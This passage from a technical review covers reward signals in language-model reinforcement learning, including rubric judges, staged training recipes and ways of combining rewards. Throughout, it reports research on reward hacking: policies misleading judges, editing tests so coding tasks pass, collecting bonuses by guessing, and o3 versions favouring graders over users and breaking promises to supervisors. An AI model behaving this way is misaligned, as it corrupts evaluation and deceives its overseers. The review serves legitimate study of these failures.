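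Every 25 steps, the researchers measured what share of the criteria the judge had newly marked as met were rejected by the whole panel. With the weak judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end, when it reached 0.316.

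The weak judge made mistakes about seven times as often as the other judge, but both made the same kinds in similar proportions. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, credited claims that a response implied but did not state, and accepted a related point in place of the required one.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to detect the peak without a panel. They had the policy write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then measured the probability it assigned to those responses without the rubric. This probability rises as the policy learns to do what the rubric asks for unprompted. In every run, it peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score, while the training judge's score kept rising until the end of the run or close to it.

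A strong judge cannot correct a flawed rubric. The panel preferred the policy trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of medical prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when it compared overall quality without one. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. Over 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, so the policy learned to include more, and its responses contained more false claims. No people compared the responses, so the panel could be wrong about which policy is better. However, models that score text tend to favour long answers, and without the rubric the panel preferred the shorter ones.

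Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted a known bias in a judge to see when a policy would start exploiting it. They added 0.5 to the reward whenever a response had a chosen feature, such as self-praise or certain words, and also recorded the score without this bonus. The 4-billion-parameter policy exploited the bias in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. It tended to start earlier when good responses already had the feature more often than bad ones. Training with an unaltered judge raised the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. Because the researchers chose the size of the bonus, these runs show how exploitation develops but not how often it happens with real judges.

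A policy can still learn to exploit a judge that reasons, though it may take longer. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained policies for up to 1,200 steps. Policies trained with judges that did not reason reached the top grade from those judges while their grades from the reference judge fell. Policies trained with reasoning judges got high grades from both. When the researchers read the responses, they found that at least one of these policies had learned to write text that misled the judge instead of answering the request. The reference judge gave that text high grades too, and changing its instructions did not help. The policy also beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of comparisons on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. A second judge therefore may not reveal that a policy has learned to exploit the first.

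To predict which of a judge's weaknesses a policy will find first, *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) multiplies how often the policy already writes a given kind of bad response by how often the judge accepts that kind. If one kind makes up 4% of responses and the judge accepts it 30% of the time, 256 responses contain about three rewarded examples of it. If another kind makes up 1% and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, they contain about two, so the policy should find the first kind sooner.

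They tested this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics questions, with seven judges and 36 main runs. The policy exploited the judge in 12 runs, and in all 12 it first exploited the weakness with the highest product. The weakness that the judge accepted most often was the first exploited in only six of those runs. The policy exploited the judge only on hard questions, where a bad response that the judge accepts may be the only one in its group to earn a reward. In a group of eight, a response that alone earns a reward gets an advantage of 2.65, compared with 0.58 for each rewarded response when six earn one.

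The policy rarely wrote such responses on its own, so Lyu and colleagues first fine-tuned it on examples of them. Without this fine-tuning, it did not exploit the judge within 300 training steps. The results are better at predicting which weakness a policy will find first than whether an ordinary policy will find one.

### Do these findings conflict?

Most of the apparent contradiction between the studies of exploitation and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* comes from what each experiment measured. The runs in *A Cheap Verifier* lasted only 50 to 100 steps. The policy that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with a weak judge was also still improving at that point, and began to decline only after step 200. Steps differ in size between experiments, so the step counts are only roughly comparable.

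A cheap judge can also be strong. In the test of 52 models, GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge in Mahmoud's experiment, cost about one-eighteenth as much as Claude Opus 4.6 to grade the same answers in the same way.

The reference judges in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* scored the policies with the same kind of rubric used in training. They could detect when a training judge misapplied a criterion, but not when the criteria themselves rewarded worse answers. There are signs that this happened in the legal and financial runs, where responses grew from about 2,000 tokens to about 4,900, almost the maximum allowed. By the end, the limit cut off between 35% and 96% of responses. The researchers did not test whether the extra text was useful.

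The experiments therefore support using a cheap judge for a short training run, with a different kind of evaluation to decide when to stop. They do not show that a cheap judge is good enough for a long run.

### Making judges harder to exploit

A developer can rely less on the judge's opinion by checking some criteria with a fixed rule. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions about images. When a criterion has a definite answer, such as the time shown on a clock, a language model copies the answer out of the response, and a fixed rule compares it with the correct one. For other criteria, the language model acts as a judge and gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1.

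The model that copies out the value receives neither the correct answer nor the image, since either could lead it to report the correct answer when the response did not contain it. The rubric marks some criteria as essential. A response that fails one of them, or only partly meets two or more, gets a total reward of zero, so a good explanation cannot make up for a wrong answer.

Yu and colleagues trained the language model for this work by reinforcement learning, and it reached 95.0% accuracy on individual criteria. They then trained a 30-billion-parameter policy on three datasets and compared the results with training that checked only final answers. The average over 15 benchmarks rose from 76.4 to 77.7, from 76.4 to 78.1 and from 77.4 to 78.2. The gains are modest, and the researchers used the same benchmarks to choose which version of each policy to report. The method also helps only where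 a response states something that a rule can check. It could verify what a response says about the median function's speed, but checking whether the function works would still require running it.

Other methods change the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly removes some criteria from each rubric at every training step, so the criteria keep changing. The judge scores all responses in a group on the same remaining criteria, which keeps their rewards comparable. Removing 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before training begins, so developers could use both methods.

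### Does training make a model side with its grader?

A policy might learn to work out what its grader rewards and produce that, which is a more general skill than exploiting one judge's weaknesses. As long as the grader rewarded good work, such a policy would behave just like one that aimed to do the task well.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether models were trying to please their graders or their users by giving them false beliefs about what each preferred. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents saying, for example, that the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and users preferred single ones. They taught a second copy the reverse. If each copy then wrote code in the style it believed the grader preferred, the model was putting the grader's preferences ahead of the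 users'.

The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more strongly with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and invented European law. When the conflict in the documents was between two of those other parties, behaviour changed much less over the run.

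In another test, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time when it believed the reverse. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

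Learning to cheat on tests had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a version of gpt-oss-120b that passed coding tasks by editing the tests. For one choice of coding style, the belief that the grader preferred an option raised this model's use of that option by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model. For Kimi K2.5, the effect grew only from 2 points to 15.

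The evidence that this tendency grows during training comes from a single run, and the increase was small or uncertain on two of the four main coding tests. The invented documents described an automatic code grader, so Højmark and colleagues did not test whether judge models encourage the tendency more than execution checks do. A policy that has learned to look for what a grader accepts could do so with either kind of grader.

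## Giving each signal its own prompts or training stage

The simplest way to use several scorers is to score each response with only one of them. A developer can choose the scorer by prompt, using a test suite to score solutions to coding problems and a reward model to score poems. They can also train on one signal first and another later. Several published recipes do both.

### Switching by prompt

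Gulhane and Indurthi (2025), in *Beyond Monolithic Rewards*, write the switch as a formula. The reward for response $i$ to prompt $g$ is

$$R_{g,i}=\begin{cases}R^{\text{rule}}_{g,i} & \text{if a rule can check the response}\\[2pt] R^{\text{RM}}_{g,i} & \text{if the prompt is open-ended}\end{cases}$$

The HARMO method trains models to answer questions about images. A rule gives a pass-or-fail reward to answers such as numbers, equations and multiple-choice letters, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model scores free text. HARMO then adds a reward for correct formatting and a penalty for wrong answers that are shorter than the shortest right answer in their group.

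Switching scorers by prompt suits GRPO because all the responses in a group answer the same prompt, so they share a scorer. GRPO never compares a test result of 1 for a median function with a preference score of 3 for a poem. Dividing by the group's standard deviation also makes advantages similar in size across the two kinds of group.

HARMO leaves out that division, so the scale of each scorer matters. Test results of 1, 1, 0 and 0 would give advantages of 0.5 and -0.5, while preference scores of 1, 2, 3 and -2 would give 0, 1, 2 and -3. The open-ended prompt could then influence the policy up to six times as strongly as the coding prompt, unless the developer rescaled the scores.

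Even when each signal has its own prompts, the mix of prompts does not fully determine the balance between the signals. Suppose half the prompts are coding problems so hard that 72% of their groups contain no success and so provide no training signal. If nearly every open-ended group provides one, the open-ended prompts supply about 78% of the groups that change the policy.

Gulhane and Indurthi trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 21,192 questions, about three-quarters of which had answers a rule could check. Its average score on three mathematics benchmarks was 39.3 before training. It rose to 42.3 with the reward model alone, 44.4 with the switch, and 45.1 with both the switch and the formatting reward. Replacing the reward model with a tiny program that measured how similar a response was to a reference answer still gave 43.8, so most of the gain probably came from the rule.

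The experiment provides little evidence about open-ended answers. The benchmarks all compare responses with known answers, and scores outside mathematics barely moved. The experiment does support using a rule wherever one exists.

A switch also depends on sorting the prompts correctly. In *AgentOmnia* (2026), a router uses the information attached to each task to send the response to a rule, a rubric or both. If the rule fails to run, a judge model scores the response instead. This avoids giving good work a zero because of a technical fault, but it can mix rewards from two scorers in one group. A lenient judge would then give an advantage to the responses on which the rule failed to run.

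### Eight stages in Rufus-Air

Training in stages separates the signals in time. In *Rufus-Air* (September 2026), Chang, Cheng and colleagues describe a detailed example from Amazon. They started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a public model with 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active for each token. They first ran supervised fine-tuning on about 9 million examples, then seven stages of reinforcement learning, each starting from the policy produced by the previous stage.

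The table lists those seven stages in order, with one target benchmark for each. The last column gives the score of the finished model.

| Stage | Source of the reward | Benchmark | Before | After | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Answer matching and checking programs | GPQA (science) | 68.2 | 73.5 | 75.6 |
| Coding | Tests | LiveCodeBench v6 | 68.6 | 75.9 | 76.4 |
| Instruction following | Checking programs and a judge model | IFBench | 63.8 | 77.8 | 76.9 |
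| General agent | Program that checks the final state of a database | MCP-Atlas | 35.0 | 42.8 | 45.3 |
| Coding agent | Tests | SWE-bench Verified | 65.6 | 67.8 | 65.6 |
| Search agent | Judge model that sees the known answer | Seal-0 | 48.6 | 54.0 | 51.4 |
| RLHF | Reward model | Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 38.6 | 53.0 | 53.0 |

Chang and colleagues ordered the stages mainly by how easily a policy could exploit each reward, and partly from basic skills to advanced ones, so tests and answer matching come first and the preference score comes last. The instruction-following stage uses a judge model but comes before two agent stages with programmed checks. They reason that the policy already followed instructions fairly well, which left it little room to exploit the judge. They saw no serious reward hacking in that stage.

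Putting an exploitable reward late doesn't shorten the time that training spends on it, although they also say it does, because a stage of 30 steps is equally long wherever it comes. The clearer benefit of putting it last is that no later stage builds on habits the policy learned by exploiting the reward, though no later stage can correct those habits either.

Separate stages also let developers adjust the training method to the reward. The coding stage sampled 64 responses per problem, while the instruction-following stage sampled 16. In the search stage, the judge sometimes gave the same answer different scores. Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify such noise, so Chang and colleagues ran that stage with and without the division. Over the course of training, the policy answered 55.8% to 64.8% of held-out questions correctly without the division, compared with 49.7% to 58.7% with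 it. Accuracy was higher without the division at every comparison.

Training in stages did not prevent reward hacking within a stage. An early version of the search reward included a bonus for putting a final answer in the required format, and the policy learned to collect the bonus by guessing without searching. The developers removed the bonus and required at least two successful tool calls for any positive reward. A policy could still make two pointless searches and answer from memory, and the developers checked samples for this behavior instead of trying to prevent it with the reward.

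### The preference stage

For the last stage, Chang and colleagues used Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a public reward model. They wanted to make final responses shorter and more helpful, because responses had grown longer during fine-tuning and earlier reinforcement learning without becoming correspondingly more useful. They also wanted to discourage harmful responses, which no earlier reward had addressed.

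The prompts came from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human comparisons of responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. Removing examples with empty or otherwise defective responses cut the set from 112,052 examples to 75,815. Training used only the prompts, not the human choices, and the reward model scored the policy's own responses.

A length penalty lowered the score of overlong responses, but only when the score was positive. This rule is odd for a preference score, which has no natural zero. The zero point might matter a lot, since the reward model gave even the chosen responses supplied with HH-RLHF an average score of -4.23, whereas the chosen responses in another dataset averaged 17.06.

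Arena-Hard v2 measures how often a judge model, here Claude Sonnet 4, prefers a model's response over one from an early version of GPT-4. The final stage raised the win rate from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. The finished model still trailed the official GLM-4.5-Air, which was built from the same base and scored 60.3% on creative writing. During training, the developers also tracked the reward model's scores for responses to Arena-Hard prompts. Training used the same reward model, so those scores could have kept rising even if quality had started to fall.

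Chang and colleagues report three things that did not work:

- Training on the unfiltered HH-RLHF prompts noticeably harmed other skills, especially coding and instruction following.
- Prompts from HelpSteer3, a more varied dataset, were hard for the reward model to score reliably. The reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse.
- Prompts with complicated instructions or agent tasks were unsuitable, because the reward model could not reliably tell whether a response met all the requirements.

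The last two findings suggest that the choice of prompts still matters when the preference score has its own training stage. It seems safer to use a reward model only on prompts whose answers it can judge, which in effect means turning it on or off by prompt within that stage. The paper gives no figures for these failures, so it is hard to tell how much damage each did.

### Did the earlier gains survive?

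Most of the gains from earlier stages lasted through later training, even though giving each reward its own stage does not protect them, since every stage changes the same weights. The finished model scored higher on GPQA and MCP-Atlas than it had right after the relevant stage, and its IFBench score was within a point of the earlier result. Its LiveCodeBench score was also higher, though the test conditions were slightly different.

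The coding-agent stage added 2.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, but the finished model had lost the whole gain. Nobody tested the model on this benchmark between the search and RLHF stages, so either stage could be responsible. On Seal-0, a set of search questions, the search stage added 5.4 points, and the finished model kept only 2.8 of them. Only the RLHF stage followed the search stage, so either it did some harm or the drop was chance. Scores on two other search benchmarks hardly changed over the RLHF stage. The developers' checks of mathematics and instruction following also changed little, by about 1.3 points at most.

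Comparing a stage's result only with the finished model's can hide losses at the stages in between. The GPQA score was 73.5 after the reasoning stage but 67.9 after the coding stage, slightly below its level before any reinforcement learning. It then rose to 76.4 after the general-agent stage. Some of this is noise, because two measurements of the same policy after instruction following gave 71.1 and 73.4. But the coding stage may have undone the reasoning gain, and later stages may have restored it.

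The results show that this order worked, but not that it was the best one. Chang and colleagues say that earlier experiments and the available computing power shaped it. In the only comparison of orders they report, instruction following improved more when training started from the reasoning policy than from the fine-tuned one. They did not try moving the preference stage earlier, so the central idea behind the order remains untested.

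### DeepSeek-R1's last 400 steps

DeepSeek used different reward signals for different prompts and training stages in DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning model of January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) begins with R1-Zero, a version trained only with rule-based rewards for correct answers, passing code and the right format. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

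The recipe for R1 itself has four steps.

1. Fine-tune the base model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning.
2. Train on reasoning problems with rule-based rewards, plus a reward for keeping to one language.
3. Fine-tune again on about 800,000 examples. According to the preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), about 600,000 of these were reasoning examples and the rest covered tasks such as writing and translation.
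4. Run a second round of reinforcement learning for 1,700 steps, with rules for reasoning prompts and reward models for general ones.

Training used the general prompts and their preference reward only in the last 400 of those 1,700 steps. Guo and colleagues kept this phase short because they found that more steps with the preference reward could lead to reward hacking. They had already ruled out learned reward models for reasoning problems, because the policy can exploit such models during large-scale training and because retraining them takes a lot of compute.

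Each general prompt belonged to either a helpfulness set or a safety set, and each set had its own reward model. DeepSeek-V3, a language model, produced the training labels for the helpfulness model by judging each pair of responses four times in random order. The developers kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner and made sure the chosen and rejected responses had similar lengths overall. The helpfulness score therefore predicts DeepSeek-V3's preferences, which may differ from people's.

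The second round raised R1's score on Arena-Hard from 75.6 to 92.3 and on AlpacaEval 2.0, another test of general answers, from 62.1 to 87.6. Reasoning scores rose slightly, from 78.1% to 79.8% on AIME 2024 and from 64.6% to 65.9% on LiveCodeBench. These figures cover all 1,700 steps, so they don't isolate the effect of the last 400. The Arena-Hard gain may also overstate the improvement, because DeepSeek-V3 had judged the reward model's training pairs using Arena-Hard's prompt format.

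The language reward is the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the intended language, and the developers added it to the main reward. Their tests found that it made reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance, a tradeoff that is rarely measured.

### What other developers document

The GLM-5 report also describes reinforcement learning stages that move from checkable tasks to open-ended ones. The first stage covers mathematics, science, code and tool use, with pass-or-fail rewards. The second trains agents on software, terminal and search tasks. The third combines rules, reward models and judge models, and aims for correctness, a natural and empathetic tone, and quality on particular tasks such as translation.

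Z.ai found that optimising for one goal after another can gradually erode earlier skills, so it added a final repair stage. The policy writes responses to prompts from the earlier stages, and the policy saved at the end of the relevant stage acts as its teacher. Each token's advantage is

$$\log \pi_{\text{teacher}} - \log \pi_\theta$$

where the two terms are the log-probabilities that the teacher and the current policy give to the token. Training therefore makes a token more likely if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the policy does. This is *distillation*, and it needs no scorer at all.

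DeepSeek has since separated the signals further. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it trained separate specialist models and used distillation in place of the stage that had mixed different rewards. Rules or test cases score the tasks that are easy to verify. For harder tasks, the policy itself acts as the judge and applies rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its answers and its judging. DeepSeek no longer uses reward models that output only a score, the kind that supplied R1's preference reward.

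NVIDIA's reports offer the main evidence against splitting tasks into stages. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that training on all tasks at once was more stable, less prone to reward hacking and better overall than the company's earlier staged methods. The comparison is with previous models, so other changes may explain part of the improvement. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) gives a plausible reason for the benefit, which is that the policy is less likely to get worse at one kind of task while learning another when every update includes them all.

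NVIDIA still used a separate stage for preference training in two of these models. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes training on all the verifiable tasks together, followed by an RLHF stage. Nemotron 3 Super adds a software engineering stage between the two, because attempts at software tasks take much longer to generate and would delay the other tasks. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a single stage of training with verifiable rewards that includes chat and safety alongside code and mathematics.

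The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model for images and text that is likewise trained on tasks with known answers separately from preferences. Even for the tasks with known answers, the reward system uses a 72-billion-parameter model to assess both the answer and the reasoning, so a stage for "verifiable" tasks can have some of the weaknesses of a judge model.

These recipes differ on whether to separate the verifiable tasks from each other, but Rufus-Air, DeepSeek-R1, Nemotron 3 Nano and Nemotron 3 Super all bring in preferences last. This is only modest evidence that the order is right, because developers copy each other's recipes.

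### A prompt that needs both scores

Suppose a prompt asks for a working median function that a beginner can follow. Response B is the best of the four because it is correct and well explained. But scoring this prompt only with a good test suite would reward A and B equally, and scoring it only with the reward model would favour C, which is broken.

Training on the tests first and the preference score second can do better. The exact solution that Zeng and colleagues give for a KL-penalised objective shows why. Let $\pi_0$ be the original policy, $r_1$ the test result and $r_2$ the preference score, and let each stage use the policy it starts from as its reference model. If both stages reach their best policies, then

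$$\pi_1 \propto \pi_0\, e^{r_1/\beta_1}, \qquad \pi_2 \propto \pi_1\, e^{r_2/\beta_2} \propto \pi_0\, e^{r_1/\beta_1 + r_2/\beta_2}$$

Suppose the original policy writes each function a quarter of the time and the first stage uses $\beta_1 = 0.25$. The policy then writes A and B 49% of the time each, and C and D about 1% each. A second stage with $\beta_2 = 1$ raises B to 71%, with A at 26% and C at 4%. This is the desired result, since the tests made C rare and the preference score raised B, the better of the two working functions.

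The protection fails if $\beta_2$ is too small. With $\beta_2 = 0.2$, the policy writes C 73% of the time and B 27%. C overtakes B when $\beta_2$ falls below 0.25, because the preference stage doesn't test whether functions work. Its only safeguard is that it starts from a policy that seldom writes broken ones. Keeping the preference stage short, as DeepSeek did, similarly limits the damage.

The formula also gives the same final policy whichever stage comes first. In this idealised case, training on two signals in turn is equivalent to training once on a weighted sum of them. Any advantage of putting preferences last must come from factors the formula leaves out, such as early stopping or the policy failing to find good responses.

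Real stages also tend to use different prompts. Rufus-Air's preference stage used general conversations, so any improvement in code readability would have to carry over from those conversations. None of its benchmarks measures readability, so nobody knows whether that happened. Adding coding prompts to the stage would be risky, because the same Skywork reward model did little better than guessing when Paul and colleagues tested it on misleading pairs of programs.

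A prompt like this one therefore needs two scores for each response. Rufus-Air already does this in its instruction-following stage, which lists the conditions a response must meet, checks some with a program and others with a judge model, and gives a reward only if the response meets them all. For the median function, the conditions could be that the code passes its tests and that a beginner could follow it. B would earn 1 and the others 0, giving B an advantage of 1.73 and the others -0.58. But A would then get the same negative advantage as C and D, even though A's code works and theirs does not.

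## Adding the scores together

The simplest way to use an execution check and a preference score on the same response is to add them. With a weight $w_k$ for each signal $k$, the reward for response $i$ is

$$R_i = \sum_k w_k\, r_{k,i}$$

GRPO then computes advantages from these totals as if they came from a single scorer.

A sum is easy to compute, and it still separates responses when one scorer gives them all the same score. It also reduces the effect of a scorer's mistakes. Suppose a badly written test rejects every function except A. Function B works, but the tests alone would give it an advantage of -0.58. Adding the preference score raises that to 0.39. The main difficulty is choosing how much weight to give each score.

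### How much the test result must weigh

With equal weights, the four median functions earn totals of 2 for A, 3 for B, 3 for C and -2 for D. C is broken, but it ties with B and scores higher than A, even though A works. If the original policy wrote each function a quarter of the time, the best policy under a KL penalty of $\beta = 1$ would write B and C 42% of the time each.

A larger weight on the test result changes the order. B overtakes C at a weight above 1, and A overtakes C at a weight above 2. The table shows the GRPO advantages when the preference score keeps a weight of 1.

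| Weight on test result | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.73 | 0.73 | -1.70 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.19 | -1.67 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 1.00 | -0.14 | -1.57 |
| 20 | 0.94 | 1.03 | -0.75 | -1.22 |

At a weight of 3, the order is right, but training still reinforces C because D's low total brings the average below C's total. C's advantage turns negative only when the weight exceeds 4. At 20, C is well below both working functions, but B's lead over A has shrunk from 0.49 to 0.09, so training hardly rewards the explanation.

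These thresholds apply only to this group. If A and D swapped preference scores, C would outscore A by 5 points, and the test result would need a weight above 5. A reward model that scored the original four 2, 4, 6 and -4 would require a weight above 4. Developers usually fix the weights before training, when they cannot know how large the gaps in later groups will be. Since preference scores have no upper limit, no fixed weight guarantees that working code always comes first. (If the developer squeezed the scores into the range from 0 to 1, any weight above 1 would do.)

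When every function in a group fails, the test result adds nothing to any total, whether its weight is 2 or 2,000. GRPO then ranks the failures by preference score alone and reinforces the most polished one at full strength.

### Spread counts as much as weight

Subtracting the group's mean shows what each signal contributes:

$$R_i - \bar{R} = \sum_k w_k\,\big(r_{k,i} - \bar{r}_k\big)$$

A signal's influence depends on its weight multiplied by the standard deviation of its scores within the group. In the median example, the standard deviation is 0.5 for the test results and 1.87 for the preference scores. With equal weights, the preference scores have 3.7 times the influence of the test results. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn music into programs, also warns that any reward signal with high variance can dominate the total, whatever balance the developer intended.

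The balance also shifts from prompt to prompt. If 8 of 16 programs pass, the test results have a standard deviation of 0.5, but if only one passes, it is 0.24. The same weight gives the tests about half as much influence on the harder prompt. The spread of a reward model's scores also changes as the policy learns to write different responses, so the balance can drift during training even if the weights stay the same.

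Overlapping signals cause another distortion. If a reward model and a judge model both favour long answers, adding their scores rewards length twice. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, measured the overlap between rewards in models learning to call software tools. With each reward normalised across the batch, overlap accounted for 34% of the variance of the summed signal with two rewards and 57% with four. Much of it arose because most of the rewards were designed to be zero whenever the tool call was wrong.

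The proposed remedy removes the variation that the rewards share before adding them. With three or four rewards, it achieved a higher training reward than the leading alternative, but accuracy on new tasks was no better. It can also give a reward a negative weight. In one mathematics experiment with two nearly identical rewards, this trained the policy to lower the one with the smaller weight, whose score fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

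### Normalising each reward first

The leading alternative is group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation (GDPO), which Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, introduced at NVIDIA in January 2026. Their objection to the plain sum is that GRPO can give different combinations of rewards the same advantages. Take two responses and two pass-or-fail rewards. In one group, the first response earns nothing and the second earns one reward. In another group, the second response earns both. GRPO gives advantages of -1 and 1 in both cases, although earning two rewards is a bigger success than earning one. (Liu and colleagues use the sample standard deviation, which makes these -0.71 and 0.71.)

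GDPO normalises each reward within the group before adding:

$$A_{k,i} = \frac{r_{k,i}-\mathrm{mean}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})}{\mathrm{std}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})}, \qquad S_i = \sum_k w_k A_{k,i}$$

It then subtracts the mean of $S$ over the whole training batch and divides by the batch standard deviation, which keeps the advantages from growing as developers add rewards. In the two-response example, the second response's advantage before this scaling is 1 when it earns one reward and 2 when it earns both.

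GDPO does not always distinguish between responses that earn different rewards. When three responses each earn exactly one of two equally weighted rewards, the two sets of normalised scores cancel and all three advantages are zero, although Liu and colleagues say that GDPO gives non-zero advantages in this case.

For the median functions A, B, C and D, normalising turns the test results into 1, 1, -1 and -1 and the preference scores into 0, 0.53, 1.07 and -1.60. Their sums, before batch scaling, are 1.00 for A, 1.53 for B, 0.07 for C and -2.60 for D. The two working functions now have the highest scores, and C, which tied with B under the plain sum, scores far below B.

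That order depends on the scores in this group. GDPO in effect makes passing the tests worth 1.87/0.5, or 3.74 preference points, so a broken function still ranks above a working one if its preference score is higher by more than that. If A and D swap preference scores, the sums become -0.60 for A, 1.53 for B, 0.07 for C and -1.00 for D. Training then makes A, which is correct, less likely and C, which is broken, slightly more likely.

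Normalising can also amplify differences that mean very little. Olaleye and colleagues point out that GDPO weights each reward, on each prompt, by the inverse of its spread. Suppose the reward model gives the functions nearly equal scores of -0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.01. A plain sum with equal weights puts A and B far ahead of C and D. GDPO magnifies the gaps and gives exactly the same result as in the swapped example, with C ahead of A. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues more broadly that GDPO still weights rewards implicitly and leaves conflicts between them unresolved.

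### Experiments with GDPO

Liu and colleagues first trained small models to call software tools, with one reward for the right format and another for the right call. Averaged over five runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter model made correct calls 32.8% of the time with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO on the summed rewards. It used the right format 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. A 3-billion-parameter model gained less from GDPO. GRPO without division by the standard deviation did worst on format, and the smaller model never learned the format when trained this way.

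In mathematics, one reward was for a correct answer and the other for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table shows results on AIME, one of five benchmarks, in percent.

| Model | Correct, before training | Correct, GRPO | Correct, GDPO | Too long, before training | Too long, GRPO | Too long, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8 | 23.1 | 29.4 | 91.5 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4 | 50.2 | 53.1 | 85.6 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
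| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7 | 54.6 | 56.9 | 71.3 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

GDPO and GRPO both made answers much shorter but somewhat less accurate, and accuracy fell less with GDPO. On the other benchmarks, the differences between the two methods were usually smaller, and GRPO was slightly ahead on a few.

The mathematics runs also show that changing a reward's weight can have little effect. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps under either method, while its accuracy temporarily fell. With the 7-billion-parameter model, reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5 barely changed the share of overlong answers, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. Liu and colleagues conclude that a policy tends to optimize the easier reward first, and that a developer may need a very large difference in weights to prevent this.

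In coding, Liu and colleagues rewarded the share of tests passed and added a reward for short responses that passed every test. With these two rewards, GDPO's pass rates were 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points higher than GRPO's on four benchmarks. When they added a third reward, for code that ran without errors, the two methods' pass rates were within a point of each other, though GDPO's programs had fewer errors. On the TACO benchmark, the third reward cut the share of GDPO's programs with errors from 36.2% to 28.0%, but it also lowered the pass rate from 48.4% to 45.1%.

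A program can check every reward in these experiments, so they don't show whether GDPO suits a learned preference score. Evidence from closer cases is mixed. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris et al., 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to describe images, using a judge-based score for accuracy, another for completeness and a third for the quality of the writing. Normalising the scores separately raised the model's result on a benchmark of accuracy and completeness from 43.3 to 52.0. Summing them first lowered it from 43.3 to 38.0 and also worsened the model's results on the other two benchmarks. In mathematics with a learned scorer of reasoning steps, however, *G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu et al., 2026) reports average accuracies of 37.6% for GDPO, 36.0% to 39.5% for weighted sums and 42.1% for its own method, which always ranks correct answers first.

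### When the easier reward takes over

Adding a reasonable second reward can make a policy worse at its main task. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 models to write programs, with one reward for passing every test and another for running in under 60 milliseconds. Fast, correct programs existed, so the goals were compatible. The table shows the share of new problems that each model solved within four attempts.

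| Training | 1.7B parameters | 4B parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 45.9% |
| Tests only | 32.5% | 59.3% |
| Tests and speed, added | 9.6% | 35.0% |
| Tests and speed, each normalised first | 14.8% | 37.2% |

Both ways of combining the rewards left the models worse than before training. The policies learned to write programs that were fast but wrong, because speed is much easier to achieve than correctness. The same thing happened in mathematics with a reward for answers under 200 tokens, where the larger model's answers shrank to an average of nine tokens, just enough to state a guess.

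Reducing the weight on the easy reward did not reliably stop models from exploiting it. In another experiment, Li and colleagues rewarded negative final answers, which were correct for only about 5% of the problems. The smaller model eventually gave negative answers almost every time, at all weights from 0.1 to 0.5, though smaller weights delayed this. But the larger model kept nearly all of its accuracy at a weight of 0.1.

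They attribute this to hard problems. Suppose all 16 programs in a group fail, 8 of them are fast, and speed has a weight of 0.1. GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels that weight, just as it amplifies a small bonus for code that runs. GRPO therefore reinforces fast failures at full strength on every problem the policy cannot yet solve.

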